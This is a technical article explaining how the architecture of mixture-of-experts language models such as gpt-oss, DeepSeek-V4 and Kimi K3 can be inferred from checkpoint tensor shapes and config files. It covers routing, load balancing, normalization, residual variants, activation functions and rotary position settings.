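gᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ, with j running over T

output = Eₛ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over T

The sigmoid σ keeps each score between 0 and 1. The bias bᵢ affects which experts the layer selects but not their weights. Suppose k is 2, four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and their biases are −0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0. The sums are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, so the layer selects the second and third experts, even though the first has the highest score. Their weights are 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55 and 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45.

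For V4, DeepSeek replaced σ(z) with √ln(1 + eᶻ), which has no upper limit. The new function has no parameters, so the tensors look the same as before. Some models also multiply the routed experts' total by a fixed factor, which is 2.83 in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a model for images and text. This factor is also a setting and doesn't affect any tensor's shape.

The vectors a and b both have one number per expert. In gpt-oss, a affects both which experts are selected and how they are weighted, and training sets it in the same way as the model's other parameters. In the DeepSeek formula, b affects only the selection, and a separate rule sets it during training. Because the two vectors have the same shape, a reader can tell them apart only by name or by experimenting with the running model.

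### What the tensors show

In one layer of a model listed on Hugging Face, the experts' first matrices form two tensors of 64 × 2,048 × 1,536, and their final matrices form one tensor of 64 × 1,536 × 2,048. The layer's normalization vector has 2,048 numbers, so the hidden size must be 2,048, and the layer has 64 experts that are each 1,536 wide. A separate vector of 64 numbers, `e_score_correction_bias`, is the selection bias b.

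Shared experts have their own tensors. In Ollama's listing for Qwen 3.5, the routed experts' final matrices form a tensor of 512 × 2,048 × 256, and a single 512 × 2,048 matrix beside it belongs to a shared expert. The total width of the shared experts is easier to read than their number, because software often stores them as one block. Two shared experts of width 3,072 can do exactly the same arithmetic as one of width 6,144.

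Some models begin with one or more dense layers, which have an ordinary feed-forward block and no router. Loading code hosted on the package site Hex, from the GGUF-running program llama.cpp, shows the difference. The code loads three plain matrices for each of these dense layers, and a router and stacks of experts for each later layer, plus a bias vector if the file has one.

As in gpt-oss, these shapes don't show k, the number of routed experts the model selects per token. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have the same number of routed experts, of the same width, and one shared expert each. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives k as eight for GLM-5, while a copy of V4-Flash's config on Hugging Face gives it as six.

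| Model | Routed experts per layer | Expert width | Shared experts | Routed experts selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 2,880 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 2,048 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 2,048 | 1 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 3,072 | 2 | 16 |

### Latent experts in Kimi K3

Kimi K3's routed experts work on a shorter vector than the rest of the model. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, proposed this design to get more accuracy from a given amount of computation and a given number of parameters. NVIDIA's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* describes its two extra matrices: one shortens the token's vector before the layer sends it to the experts, and the other restores the full length after the layer has combined their outputs. In K3, the layer computes:

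c = D x

output = shared experts(x) + U · norm(Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(c))

D is a 3,584 × 7,168 matrix and U is 7,168 × 3,584. Moonshot added the normalization step before U. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that the routed path multiplies by about four matrices in a row, and the numbers can grow too large without this step.

A large model's experts are spread across many chips, which must send token vectors to one another. Halving the vectors' length halves both this traffic and the size of each expert. At full width, K3's 896 experts per layer would have 5.4 trillion parameters in total, twice as many as they have now.

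The design is easy to recognize in a checkpoint because the routed experts' matrices have a side of 3,584, while the shared experts and the attention layers use 7,168. D and U connect the two sizes. The header also shows the router's input width, on which two sources disagree. According to codepointer, the router runs on the shortened vector, but *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes LatentMoE as keeping the routing at the original width. A router matrix of 896 × 3,584 would confirm the first account, and one of 896 × 7,168 would confirm the second.

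### Counting Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so 92 layers have experts. Each routed expert has three matrices, two that take in the 3,584-number vector and produce 3,072 numbers each, and one that goes back. That makes:

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 33,030,144 parameters per expert

92 × 896 × 33,030,144 = 2,722,740,830,208

The routed experts therefore hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98 percent of the roughly 2.78 trillion that codepointer reports for the whole model. Two conversions of the checkpoint agree. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* gives the same figure for the routed experts, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) lists 276 stacks of expert matrices, three for each of 92 layers.

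For any one token, the router selects 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, or one in 56. Those 16 have 528 million parameters per layer and 48.6 billion across the model, less than half of the 104 billion active parameters that Moonshot advertises. The rest comes from parts that process every token:

| Part | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| 16 routed experts in each of 92 layers | 48.6 |
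| Two shared experts in each of 92 layers | 12.2 |
| Matrices D and U | 4.7 |
| Routers | 0.6 |
| Feed-forward block of the dense layer | 0.7 |
| Attention in all 93 layers | 36.2 |
| Output matrix | 1.2 |
| Total | 104.2 |

The attention figure follows from the shapes in the previous section, assuming the decay projection narrows to 128 numbers and the gate in the MLA layers is as large as in the KDA layers. As in OpenAI's count for gpt-oss, the total includes the output matrix but not the embedding matrix. The total matches codepointer's 104.2 billion. It would be 103.9 billion if the routers read the shortened vector, so the match slightly favors full-width routing.

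Attention makes up 1.3 percent of K3's stored parameters but more than a third of its active ones, so a reader who looked only at file sizes would badly underestimate its share of the computation. The dense layer's feed-forward block is 33,792 wide, which gives it 727 million parameters. An MoE layer uses 718 million per token outside attention, so Moonshot probably chose the width to make the two kinds of layer need about the same amount of computation per token.

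If k were missing, a reader could calculate it from a published count of active parameters, here 104.2 billion. Each routed expert used per token adds 3.04 billion active parameters, and everything except the routed experts comes to 55.6 billion. Subtracting 55.6 from 104.2 and dividing by 3.04 gives k = 16.

### Hash routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V3's first few layers were dense. In V4, those layers have experts, but a fixed rule called a hash function replaces the router's choice. It assigns experts to each token based on the token's ID number, so the same token always goes to the same experts in these layers, whatever the text around it.

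The hash layers' routing rule is stored as a table, which NVIDIA's code for loading V4 calls `tid2eid`, short for token ID to expert ID. The table has one row per vocabulary entry and one column per selected expert, so its width reveals k, the number of experts selected per token, which weight files usually don't show. A six-column table in V4-Flash would mean that its hash layers use six experts per token, and a reader could reasonably guess that the other layers do too. The entries are expert IDs, so they don't belong in a parameter count.

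These layers still have a router matrix. FlashInfer, a library of routines for running models on graphics chips, takes the experts from the table but computes their weights from router scores, using the same square-root function as the other layers. The token's context can therefore change how much each expert contributes, but not which experts are used.

V4-Flash's config sets the number of hash layers to three, and the model's published size confirms that these layers contain experts. With a hidden size of 4,096, experts in all 43 layers would have 43 × 256 × 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 ≈ 277 billion parameters, which fits the published total of 284 billion. Experts in only 40 layers would have 258 billion, and three dense layers of ordinary size would add far fewer than the missing 26 billion.

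### What balancing leaves behind

Routers need correction during training. Otherwise, a few experts receive most of the tokens early on, improve faster than the rest, and then receive even more. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because chips with less work must wait for the busiest one.

Older models used a balance loss, an extra penalty for uneven loads that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error. It has no tensor of its own. DeepSeek-V3 relied on the selection bias b instead. Hernanz gives the rule that updates it after each training step:

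bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(1/E − ℓᵢ)

E is the number of experts, ℓᵢ is the share of all selections that went to expert i, and u is a small fixed step, commonly 0.001. Each update lowers an overloaded expert's bias by u and raises an underloaded expert's bias by u, however large the imbalance is.

Moonshot replaced this rule with Quantile Balancing for K3. According to codepointer, with nearly a thousand experts, a fixed step is either too small to keep up or so large that the loads swing back and forth. Quantile Balancing instead calculates the bias that would give each expert its fair share of tokens. *MoE World Tour*, a translated series of blog posts on the method, defines that share as mk/n tokens when m tokens each choose k of n experts. In K3, each expert's share is one token in 56.

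For each token, the method finds the cutoff score an expert must beat to be among the top k. It subtracts this cutoff from the expert's own score, without the bias, to get a margin. Suppose an expert's margins on six tokens are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and its bias is 0. Its fair share is two tokens, but it currently gets three. The third-highest margin is 0.1, so the method sets the bias to −0.1, and only the first two tokens still beat the cutoff. With steps of 0.001, the older rule would need about 100 updates to reach that bias. The method then shifts all the biases in the layer so that they average zero, and applies them at the next training step. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot estimates the margins from a histogram for each expert, because sorting the scores of millions of tokens across many machines would be impractical.

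K3's checkpoint contains at most the final biases, a vector of 896 in each MoE layer that stays fixed when the model runs. It doesn't contain the margins, the histograms or the balancing rule. DeepSeek's rule produces the same kind of vector, so the shape doesn't show which method a developer used, though the values might offer a hint. Biases that average almost exactly zero would fit Quantile Balancing, and biases that are all multiples of 0.001 would fit DeepSeek's fixed-step rule, if the file stores enough digits to show it. Neither pattern would be proof, since a developer could center the biases under either rule.

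Moonshot's method was not a secret. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites an April 2026 test of it on a 32-billion-parameter model, three months before K3's release. *Youtu-VL 2.0* extends the method with separate biases for text and images, which would appear in a checkpoint as a second vector per layer.

The stored values reveal more about how the finished router behaves than about how the developer trained it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several released models and found that in some of K3's layers, the bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens. Occasionally it promotes an expert that the router's scores rank below 400th. They also found layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro and two Qwen models where the experts' weights had collapsed to very small values. In their own 60-billion-parameter model, switching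 off all the routed experts in such a layer barely changed the results. A parameter count calculated from tensor shapes can therefore include billions of numbers that barely affect the model's output.

The training method is hard to infer from such patterns, because several recipes could produce a wide gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer. Hernanz measured this gap, which anyone can calculate from a checkpoint, in small models with 55 million active parameters. Training with the Muon optimizer instead of the older AdamW widened the gap in the first MoE layer from 0.084 to 0.194 on average. But halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of the increase, and using Muon for only some of the tensors sometimes widened the gap further.

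### Config fields that may be defaults

The `topk_method` field in some configs identifies the expert-selection procedure that the software should run, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model was trained. K3's config, as SemiAnalysis lists it, sets the field to `noaux_tc`, where "noaux" is short for "no auxiliary loss", another name for a balance loss. NVIDIA's documentation gives the same label for DeepSeek-V4, yet *DeepSeek-V4* describes a slight balance loss that DeepSeek used alongside the bias to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

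Numerical settings can mislead in the same way. The main config for gpt-oss sets `router_aux_loss_coef`, the strength of a balance loss, to 0.9, but OpenAI may not have trained the model with that value. It appears to be the default in Hugging Face's software for gpt-oss, and such software can write a default into a config even if the developer never chose it. OpenAI's own 377-byte config has no such field. The value is also much higher than published coefficients, which are usually around 0.01 or lower. It has no effect when the model generates text.

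OpenAI may still have trained gpt-oss with a balance loss. NVIDIA's documentation for gpt-oss describes routing "without load balancing loss", but that refers to NVIDIA's implementation, which may differ from OpenAI's training setup. Hernanz lists gpt-oss-20b among the models trained with such a loss, and cites a study that looked for a trace of one in the routers of four models. Token vectors tend to share a common direction, and a router that responds to it favors the same experts for every token. The researchers argue that training with a balance loss makes the router ignore that direction. They saw this in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but not in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without a balance loss. Moonlight and Trinity Mini were also trained with a different optimizer, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. It is still better evidence than the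 0.9, because it is based on numbers that training produced.

The `initializer_range` field in V4-Flash's config is probably another leftover. It gives the spread of the random numbers that fill the tensors before training as 0.02, a common default in Hugging Face's software. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives 0.006, and *DeepSeek-V4* refers readers to V3 for any detail it doesn't specify. A wrong value in this field would go unnoticed because the field matters only during training. Settings that the software needs to run the model, such as k, are much more trustworthy, because a wrong value would visibly damage the output.

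## How normalization, layer connections and activation functions show in the files

Besides attention and the experts, a transformer has normalization steps, connections between layers, and a nonlinear function in every feed-forward block. These have few learned parameters or none. All the normalization vectors in gpt-oss-120b hold 210,240 numbers, about two of every million parameters in the model. But a program that gets any of these steps wrong will usually produce nonsense. In 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot replaced the connections between layers, which most developers had left unchanged since the first transformers.

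### RMSNorm and its scale vector

Most current models use RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. For a vector x, it computes:

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The division removes differences in overall size, so (3, −4) and (30, −40) both become (0.85, −1.13) before the multiplication by g. Training sets g, so the checkpoint stores it as its own tensor, with one entry for each number in x. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero and has no tensor. A copy of Kimi K2's config on Hugging Face sets it to 0.00001.

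GPT-2 uses an older method, layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias, so its files contain both `h.10.ln_1.weight` and `h.10.ln_1.bias`. A scale vector with no bias usually means RMSNorm, although developers can leave the bias out of layer normalization too. The names are little help in telling the two methods apart, because Hugging Face's code often uses `layernorm` in the names of RMSNorm vectors.

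A checkpoint can also lack a scale vector for a normalization that the model performs. If a matrix multiplication comes right after the normalization, a developer can multiply each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the scale vector g, then delete g. The results don't change, but the program still has to do the division. Other normalizations never have a learned scale. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3's KDA layers rescale queries and keys to a fixed length without one.

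### Where the normalization sits

In Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, four arrangements appear. In the table, F stands for either attention or the feed-forward block.

| Placement | Calculation | Normalizations per layer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the addition | norm(x + F(x)) | 2 | The original transformer |
| Before each part (pre-norm) | x + F(norm(x)) | 2 | GPT-2 |
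| After each part, before the addition | x + norm(F(x)) | 2 | OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| Before and after each part | x + norm(F(norm(x))) | 4 | Google's Gemma 3 |

A reader can recognize Gemma 3's arrangement by counting the scale vectors in a layer. The other three arrangements each have two vectors per layer, all of the same length, so a reader can't distinguish them by count or shape. The lack of a scale vector between the last layer and the output matrix suggests the original transformer's arrangement, which doesn't need one because each layer already ends with a normalization.

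Tensor names usually show where a model applies normalization, but they can mislead. In Hugging Face's code for gpt-oss, `post_attention_layernorm` comes after attention but rescales the input to the feed-forward block, so the model is pre-norm. In the code for OLMo 2, the vector with the same name rescales attention's output. The layer's other `layernorm` vector distinguishes the two cases, since it is named `input_layernorm` in gpt-oss and `post_feedforward_layernorm` in OLMo 2.

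Some models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them, which stops the attention scores from growing too large. This adds two vectors to a layer, usually called `q_norm` and `k_norm`. In Raschka's code for Qwen3, all heads share each vector, so its length equals the head width. OLMo 2 normalizes all the heads together, so its vectors are as long as the full query or key. gpt-oss has neither vector.

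Developers choose among these designs mainly to keep training stable. The Allen Institute found that OLMo 2's design helped, but Raschka points out that the institute's published comparison changed the placement of the normalization layers and added query-key normalization at the same time. So the comparison can't show how much the placement contributed.

### The ordinary residual connection

All four arrangements add F's output to x. This addition is called a residual connection. It has no parameters and leaves no tensor. In a pre-norm model, the vector that reaches the last layer is a plain sum:

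x = embedding + output₁ + output₂ + output₃ + …

The sum gives every part a direct path to the end of the model, and during training it lets corrections reach the early layers without fading. Moonshot's technical report *Attention Residuals* (2026) describes its drawbacks. Every output has a weight of 1, so the vector tends to grow with depth, and later parts have to produce larger outputs to make a difference. A later part also can't pick out one earlier output, because it receives only the total.

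### Hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4

One alternative is to give each token several vectors, called streams, and let the model learn how to move information between them. A 2024 design called hyper-connections does this. With four streams, X is a matrix with four rows, each as long as the hidden size, and each part of a layer computes:

input = r X

X_new = M X + wᵀ F(input)

The four numbers in r combine the streams into one input. The four numbers in w control how much of the output goes to each stream, and the 4 × 4 matrix M mixes the streams with one another. The model computes r, w and M separately for each token.

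The mixing matrix M causes trouble in deep models because each part multiplies the streams by another such matrix. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested hyper-connections in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the mixing matrices together amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold.

DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps M close to doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. The program first makes all entries positive by taking exponentials. It then rescales the columns to add up to 1, does the same for the rows, and repeats both steps 20 times. For example, if a smaller matrix starts with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), after one round its rows are (0.60, 0.40) and (0.33, 0.67), and its columns add up to 0.93 and 1.07. After more rounds, it settles at (0.63,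 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63).

Before the part adds its output, each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the signal can't explode no matter how many layers the model has. The scaling is only approximate after 20 rounds, and Xie and colleagues measured a maximum amplification of about 1.6.

The projection that produces r, w and M is easy to recognize in a checkpoint by its shape. It takes in all n streams at once, so one side is n times the hidden size. The other side is n² + 2n, enough for one n × n matrix and two sets of n weights. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses four streams, as DeepSeek's experiments did, the projection is 28,672 × 24, and either dimension is enough to work out that n = 4. There is also a bias of 24 numbers and three single-number scales. With two such sets in each of 61 layers, mHC would add about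 84 million parameters, or 0.005 percent of the model.

The row and column scaling has no parameters, so the files don't show it. The layer also normalizes the combined streams before the projection. This normalization has no separate tensor because DeepSeek's optimized code folds its scale vector into the projection matrix.

In the 27-billion-parameter test, mHC lowered the final loss by 0.021 compared with ordinary residual connections. Scores rose from 43.8 to 51.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 59.0 to 63.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Training took 6.7 percent longer. The four streams add little arithmetic but far more memory traffic. Xie and colleagues calculate that each part reads and writes 34 numbers per unit of hidden size to maintain the streams, compared with 3 for an ordinary residual connection. That count is for unoptimized hyper-connections, and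 DeepSeek reduced the traffic by combining operations.

DeepSeek uses mHC in place of ordinary residual connections in V4, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Raschka notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses mHC with four streams.

### Attention residuals in Kimi K3

Moonshot kept a single vector but changed how the model adds up the earlier outputs. In attention residuals, each part has a learned query vector, w, and compares it with the embedding and every earlier output. If vᵢ is one of these sources, then:

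scoreᵢ = w · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

αᵢ = softmax(scores)ᵢ

input = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

This applies the attention formula across depth, with earlier outputs in place of earlier tokens. Every token uses the same query, but the earlier outputs differ from token to token, so the attention weights can differ too.

Keeping every earlier output available takes a lot of memory and data transfer when the layers are spread over many chips. K3 therefore uses a block version, which divides the layers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group as usual. Each part then selects its input from the embedding, the totals of the finished groups, and the running total of its own group. In Moonshot's experiments, about eight groups gave most of the benefit.

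The sample code in *Attention Residuals* adds four small tensors to each layer: two queries, `attn_res_proj` and `mlp_res_proj`, and two normalization vectors, `attn_res_norm` and `mlp_res_norm`. With K3's hidden size of 7,168, these hold about 2.7 million numbers across 93 layers, or one in a million of the model's parameters. Without the tensor names, a reader could easily mistake the layout for another one, such as Gemma 3's, which also has four normalization vectors per layer (here, two ordinary ones plus the two added). The queries identify the design, because the sample code stores each as a matrix with a single row.

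The tensors don't show the size of the groups. SemiAnalysis lists `attn_res_block_size` as 12 in K3's config, but that could mean two things, and only the code that runs K3 would show which is correct. The sample code counts attention and feed-forward parts separately, so 12 would mean six layers per group and 16 groups in K3. If the setting counts whole layers, K3 has eight groups, which is closer to what Moonshot recommends.

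Moonshot advertises about 25 percent higher training efficiency for K3, with less than 2 percent overhead. The first figure appears to describe training and the second text generation. *Attention Residuals* reports that the block version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute, and that it added under 2 percent to the delay when the finished model generates text. The added training time was negligible in simple setups but could approach 4 percent with pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different chips and which very large models usually need. With 4 percent added training time, the efficiency gain is 1.25 / 1.04 = 1.20, or about 20 percent.

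The 1.25 also comes from much smaller models than K3. Moonshot fitted curves to five model sizes, the largest with 528 million active parameters, about one two-hundredth of K3's. But it chose training settings to suit the ordinary models, so the estimate should be conservative. Attention residuals also did better in a larger test, with 48 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. Scores rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU, but didn't change on the harder MMLU-Pro.

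Another developer got similar results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the block version lowered loss by about 0.017 and raised the score on a test of school mathematics by 4.9 points. The paper's smaller-scale tests also favored KDA.

Moonshot also compared its design, block attention residuals, with a light version of mHC. At all five sizes, their losses were within 0.006 of each other, and neither was consistently better. The main difference was memory traffic, which Moonshot puts at 5.5 numbers per unit of hidden size for its own design and 34 for mHC.

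In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) rebuilt attention residuals from Moonshot's description and got a much worse result. In a 7.6-billion-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 17.43 with ordinary residual connections to 18.58. This is weak evidence against K3's design, because their version selected from running totals, while Moonshot's report defines the sources as separate outputs, or separate group totals in the block version. Their training run was also very short, at about 1.3 billion tokens.

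A detail missing from the files can determine whether a design improves a model or makes it worse. Luo and colleagues also tried a version that chooses among the changes each group of layers makes and adds the result to the ordinary sum. Its perplexity was 16.00. Both versions need the same kinds of tensors, a query and a normalization vector for each part, so someone who copied the design from a checkpoint's header alone could build the wrong one.

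### Gated feed-forward blocks

The nonlinear function between the two matrices of a plain feed-forward block is called the activation function. Most newer models use a gated block, which has three matrices:

output = W₃ (φ(W₁ x) ⊙ W₂ x)

Here φ is the activation function, which the block applies to only one of the two vectors before multiplying them. Three matrices in a block therefore suggest gating. If the developer joined W₁ and W₂ into one tensor, as in gpt-oss, the joined matrix produces twice as many numbers as the next one takes in, which also suggests gating.

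None of this identifies the activation function φ. Two common choices are SiLU, which is z × σ(z), and GELU, which has a similar curve. For an input of 1, SiLU gives 0.73 and GELU gives 0.84. A gated block is called SwiGLU if it uses SiLU and GeGLU if it uses GELU, but its matrices have the same shapes either way. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes a Meta model that closely resembles Google's Gemma models but uses SwiGLU where they use GeGLU. The config normally names the function. For example, a config for a DeepSeek-V3.2 model on Hugging Face sets `hidden_act` to `silu`.

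### Constants in gpt-oss and Kimi K3

The name of the function may not be enough, because developers also modify the standard versions. OpenAI calls the function in gpt-oss SwiGLU, but its reference code computes something different. If a is an entry of W₁x and b is the matching entry of W₂x, with their biases included, the code does this:

a′ = min(a, 7)

b′ = b, limited to the range from −7 to 7

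result = a′ × σ(1.702 a′) × (b′ + 1)

The limits stop a few extreme values from dominating the output. For a = 50 and b = 20, ordinary SwiGLU gives 1,000, while OpenAI's version gives 56. The added 1 changes the output even for small values. When b is 0, ordinary SwiGLU gives 0, but OpenAI's version returns the first factor unchanged. The constant 1.702 is the usual one for approximating GELU, so the function is closer to GeGLU despite its name.

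OpenAI's 377-byte config sets the limit, `swiglu_limit`, to 7.0. The 1.702, the added 1 and the order of the numbers in the joined matrix appear only in the code. The numbers alternate between a and b. Someone who assumed the first half held all the a values would load the tensor without an error but get meaningless text.

Kimi K3 uses a newer activation function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit, or SiTU. In the config values that SemiAnalysis lists, `hidden_act` is `situ`, `activation_situ_beta` is 4.0, and `activation_situ_linear_beta` is 25.0. Moonshot's announcement says SiTU improves control of activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs.

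The name and constants suggest a smooth version of OpenAI's limits. The function c × tanh(z/c) barely changes small inputs and keeps its output between −c and c. With c = 4, it turns 1 into 0.98 and 10 into 3.95. K3 may limit the gated vector to 4 and the other one to 25 in this way, but the config doesn't give the formula. Software that runs the model needs code for SiTU. When K3 came out, SGLang's existing routines for running experts didn't support the combination of SiTU and shortened expert vectors, so its developers had to write new ones (LMSYS, 2026).

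## How position and context-length settings show in the files

The attention formula ignores word order, because its sum is the same whatever order the tokens come in. Without position information, the first attention layer gives "today" the same output in "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today", because the same five words come before it.

Developers can give a model information about token positions in several ways. The most common method has no learned parameters, so a checkpoint usually contains no sign of it and a reader has to rely on the config. The same part of the config often gives the text lengths the developer designed the model for, which is one of the few details about training in a model's files.

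### Learned positions

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. These vectors are the rows of a tensor called `wpe.weight`, which has a shape of 1,024 × 768. The number of rows is a hard limit on the model's context length, because there is no vector for a 1,025th token.

Another option is to learn how much distance should matter. The model adds a number to each attention score that depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

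score = (q · k) / √d + b(distance)

Google's T5 models sort the distances between tokens into 32 ranges and learn one bias for each range and head, so the checkpoint has a small table with 32 rows and one column per head. Few recent models do this, but Raschka mentions a relative-position bias in Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. ALiBi instead uses a fixed rule in which the penalty grows in proportion to distance, at a rate that depends only on the number of heads, so the checkpoint doesn't need to store any biases.

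### Rotary position embedding

Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair (a, b) at position m:

a′ = a cos(mω) − b sin(mω)

b′ = a sin(mω) + b cos(mω)

Each pair has its own frequency ω, the angle in radians that it turns per token. With a head width of d, the pairs are numbered from i = 0 to d/2 − 1, and their frequencies are:

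ωᵢ = θ^(−2i/d)

The constant θ is called the base. Pair 0 always turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before.

Rotating both the query and key vectors makes their match depend on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text. If a query pair and a key pair are both (1, 0) before rotation, their contribution to the score is cos(ω × distance). For tokens three apart and ω = 1, that is −0.99, whether they are tokens 7 and 10 or tokens 997 and 1,000. At the same distance, a slow pair with ω = 0.01 gives 0.9996. Fast pairs can therefore distinguish neighboring tokens, while small distances barely affect slow pairs.

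The program calculates the frequencies from θ and d. In Raschka's code for a Qwen3 attention layer, the layer receives the cosines and sines as inputs alongside the token vectors, and its weights don't contain them. Some older checkpoints store the frequencies in a tensor called `inv_freq`, and a reader can calculate the base, θ, from its second entry.

The code also determines which numbers form a pair. OpenAI's reference code for gpt-oss pairs each number in the first half of a head with the matching number in the second half, while other programs pair adjacent numbers. The query and key matrices have the same shapes either way.

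### Extending the context

A pair's wavelength is the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn:

λᵢ = 2π × θ^(2i/d)

The slow pairs cause trouble when a model processes texts longer than those it was trained on. A pair with a wavelength of 100,000 tokens turns only 15 degrees over a 4,096-token training text. Over a 50,000-token text, it turns halfway around, producing angles that did not occur in training.

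One remedy is to raise the base, which lengthens every wavelength except that of pair 0. With a head width of 64, raising the base from the traditional 10,000 to 150,000 lengthens the slowest pair's wavelength from about 47,000 tokens to 649,000. Developers usually train the model further after such a change. A developer can also train with a high base from the beginning, so finding one in a config doesn't prove that anyone raised it.

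Position interpolation divides every position by a fixed factor, so that a long text fits into the range of angles used in training. With a factor of 32, token 131,072 gets the angles that token 4,096 used to have. But this also shrinks the angle between neighboring tokens, from 57 degrees to 1.8 in pair 0, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish their order.

YaRN, a method from 2023, avoids this by treating fast and slow pairs differently. It leaves a pair unchanged if the pair makes many full turns within the original length, because the model has already been trained on every angle of that pair. It slows a pair by the full factor if the pair doesn't complete one turn, and it blends the two treatments for pairs in between.

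### The settings in gpt-oss

The main config for gpt-oss-120b gives a head width of 64, a base of 150,000, an original length of 4,096 and a YaRN factor of 32. Multiplying the last two gives the model's maximum length:

4,096 × 32 = 131,072

Two more settings, `beta_fast` and `beta_slow`, fix the limits of the mixture at 32 turns and 1 turn. Before YaRN, pair i makes 4,096 / λᵢ turns within the original length. It would make exactly 32 turns at i = 8.09 and exactly 1 at i = 17.40, so pairs 0 to 8 keep their frequencies, and pairs 18 to 31 turn 32 times more slowly. For the nine pairs between, the new frequency is:

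ω′ = ω × (1 − g + g/32), where g = (i − 8.09) / (17.40 − 8.09)

| Pair | Wavelength before YaRN (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Wavelength after YaRN (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 652 | 6.28 |
| 8 | 124 | 33 | 124 |
| 12 | 549 | 7.5 | 925 |
| 16 | 2,433 | 1.7 | 13,800 |
| 18 | 5,125 | 0.8 | 164,000 |
| 31 | 649,000 | 0.006 | 20.8 million |

The slowest pair turns by 2.3 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Over 131,072 tokens, it would turn by 73 degrees without YaRN, but with YaRN it turns by 2.3 degrees.

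These numbers alone are not enough to rebuild the model. Common YaRN software rounds the limits 8.09 and 17.40 outward to whole pairs, which would change pair 12's new wavelength from 925 to 896. The main config turns this rounding off with its `truncate` setting. The reference code also multiplies the rotated queries and keys by 0.1 × ln(32) + 1, or 1.35, which makes every attention score 1.81 times as large. This helps keep a head's attention concentrated when the context contains many more tokens. The scaling is a standard part of YaRN, and the config has no separate field for it.

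The config has a single set of RoPE settings for all 36 layers, and the reference code applies YaRN in every one. OpenAI's model card describes this context extension only for the full-attention layers. The windowed layers don't need it, because they never compare tokens more than 128 positions apart. But a reader who followed the card literally would compute slightly wrong scores in those layers, which make up half of the model.

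### Models without position encoding

Some attention layers have no explicit position encoding, a design called NoPE. Word order can still affect their output because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example about the dog and the man, "bit" comes after "dog" in one sentence and after "man" in the other, so the first layer gives "bit" a different vector in each. In the second layer, "today" can attend to "bit", so its vector can also differ between the two sentences.

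An attention head can even count positions this way. Suppose it attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and the first token has a value of 1 while the rest have 0. Its output at position n is then 1/n, which later layers could use to work out the position. The signal weakens in long texts, where the outputs at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about 0.000001.

According to Raschka, developers have recently tended to use RoPE in layers with a short window and NoPE in layers with full attention. The tensors don't show which layers use RoPE, so a reader has to check the config or the code. Kimi K3 uses NoPE in every layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that did so.

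K3 tracks token order mostly through the fixed-size memories in its 69 KDA layers. SGLang's article explains that older material in these memories has gone through more rounds of decay than recent material, so the model can use the amount of decay to infer distance. With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, 35 percent of a stored value is left after 10 tokens and 12 percent after 20. KDA computes its decay factors from the tokens, so the amount left after a given distance can vary between texts, whereas RoPE's angles are the same for every text.

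This decay is one of several ways that position gets into the model, although *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026) describes it as the only one. KDA's short convolutions give different weights to the current token and each of the three before it, which provides direct information about local order. The memory update would depend on order even without decay, because a new value replaces an old one stored under the same key. K3's 24 MLA layers also provide information about order, because they restrict attention to earlier tokens, as other attention layers in language models do.

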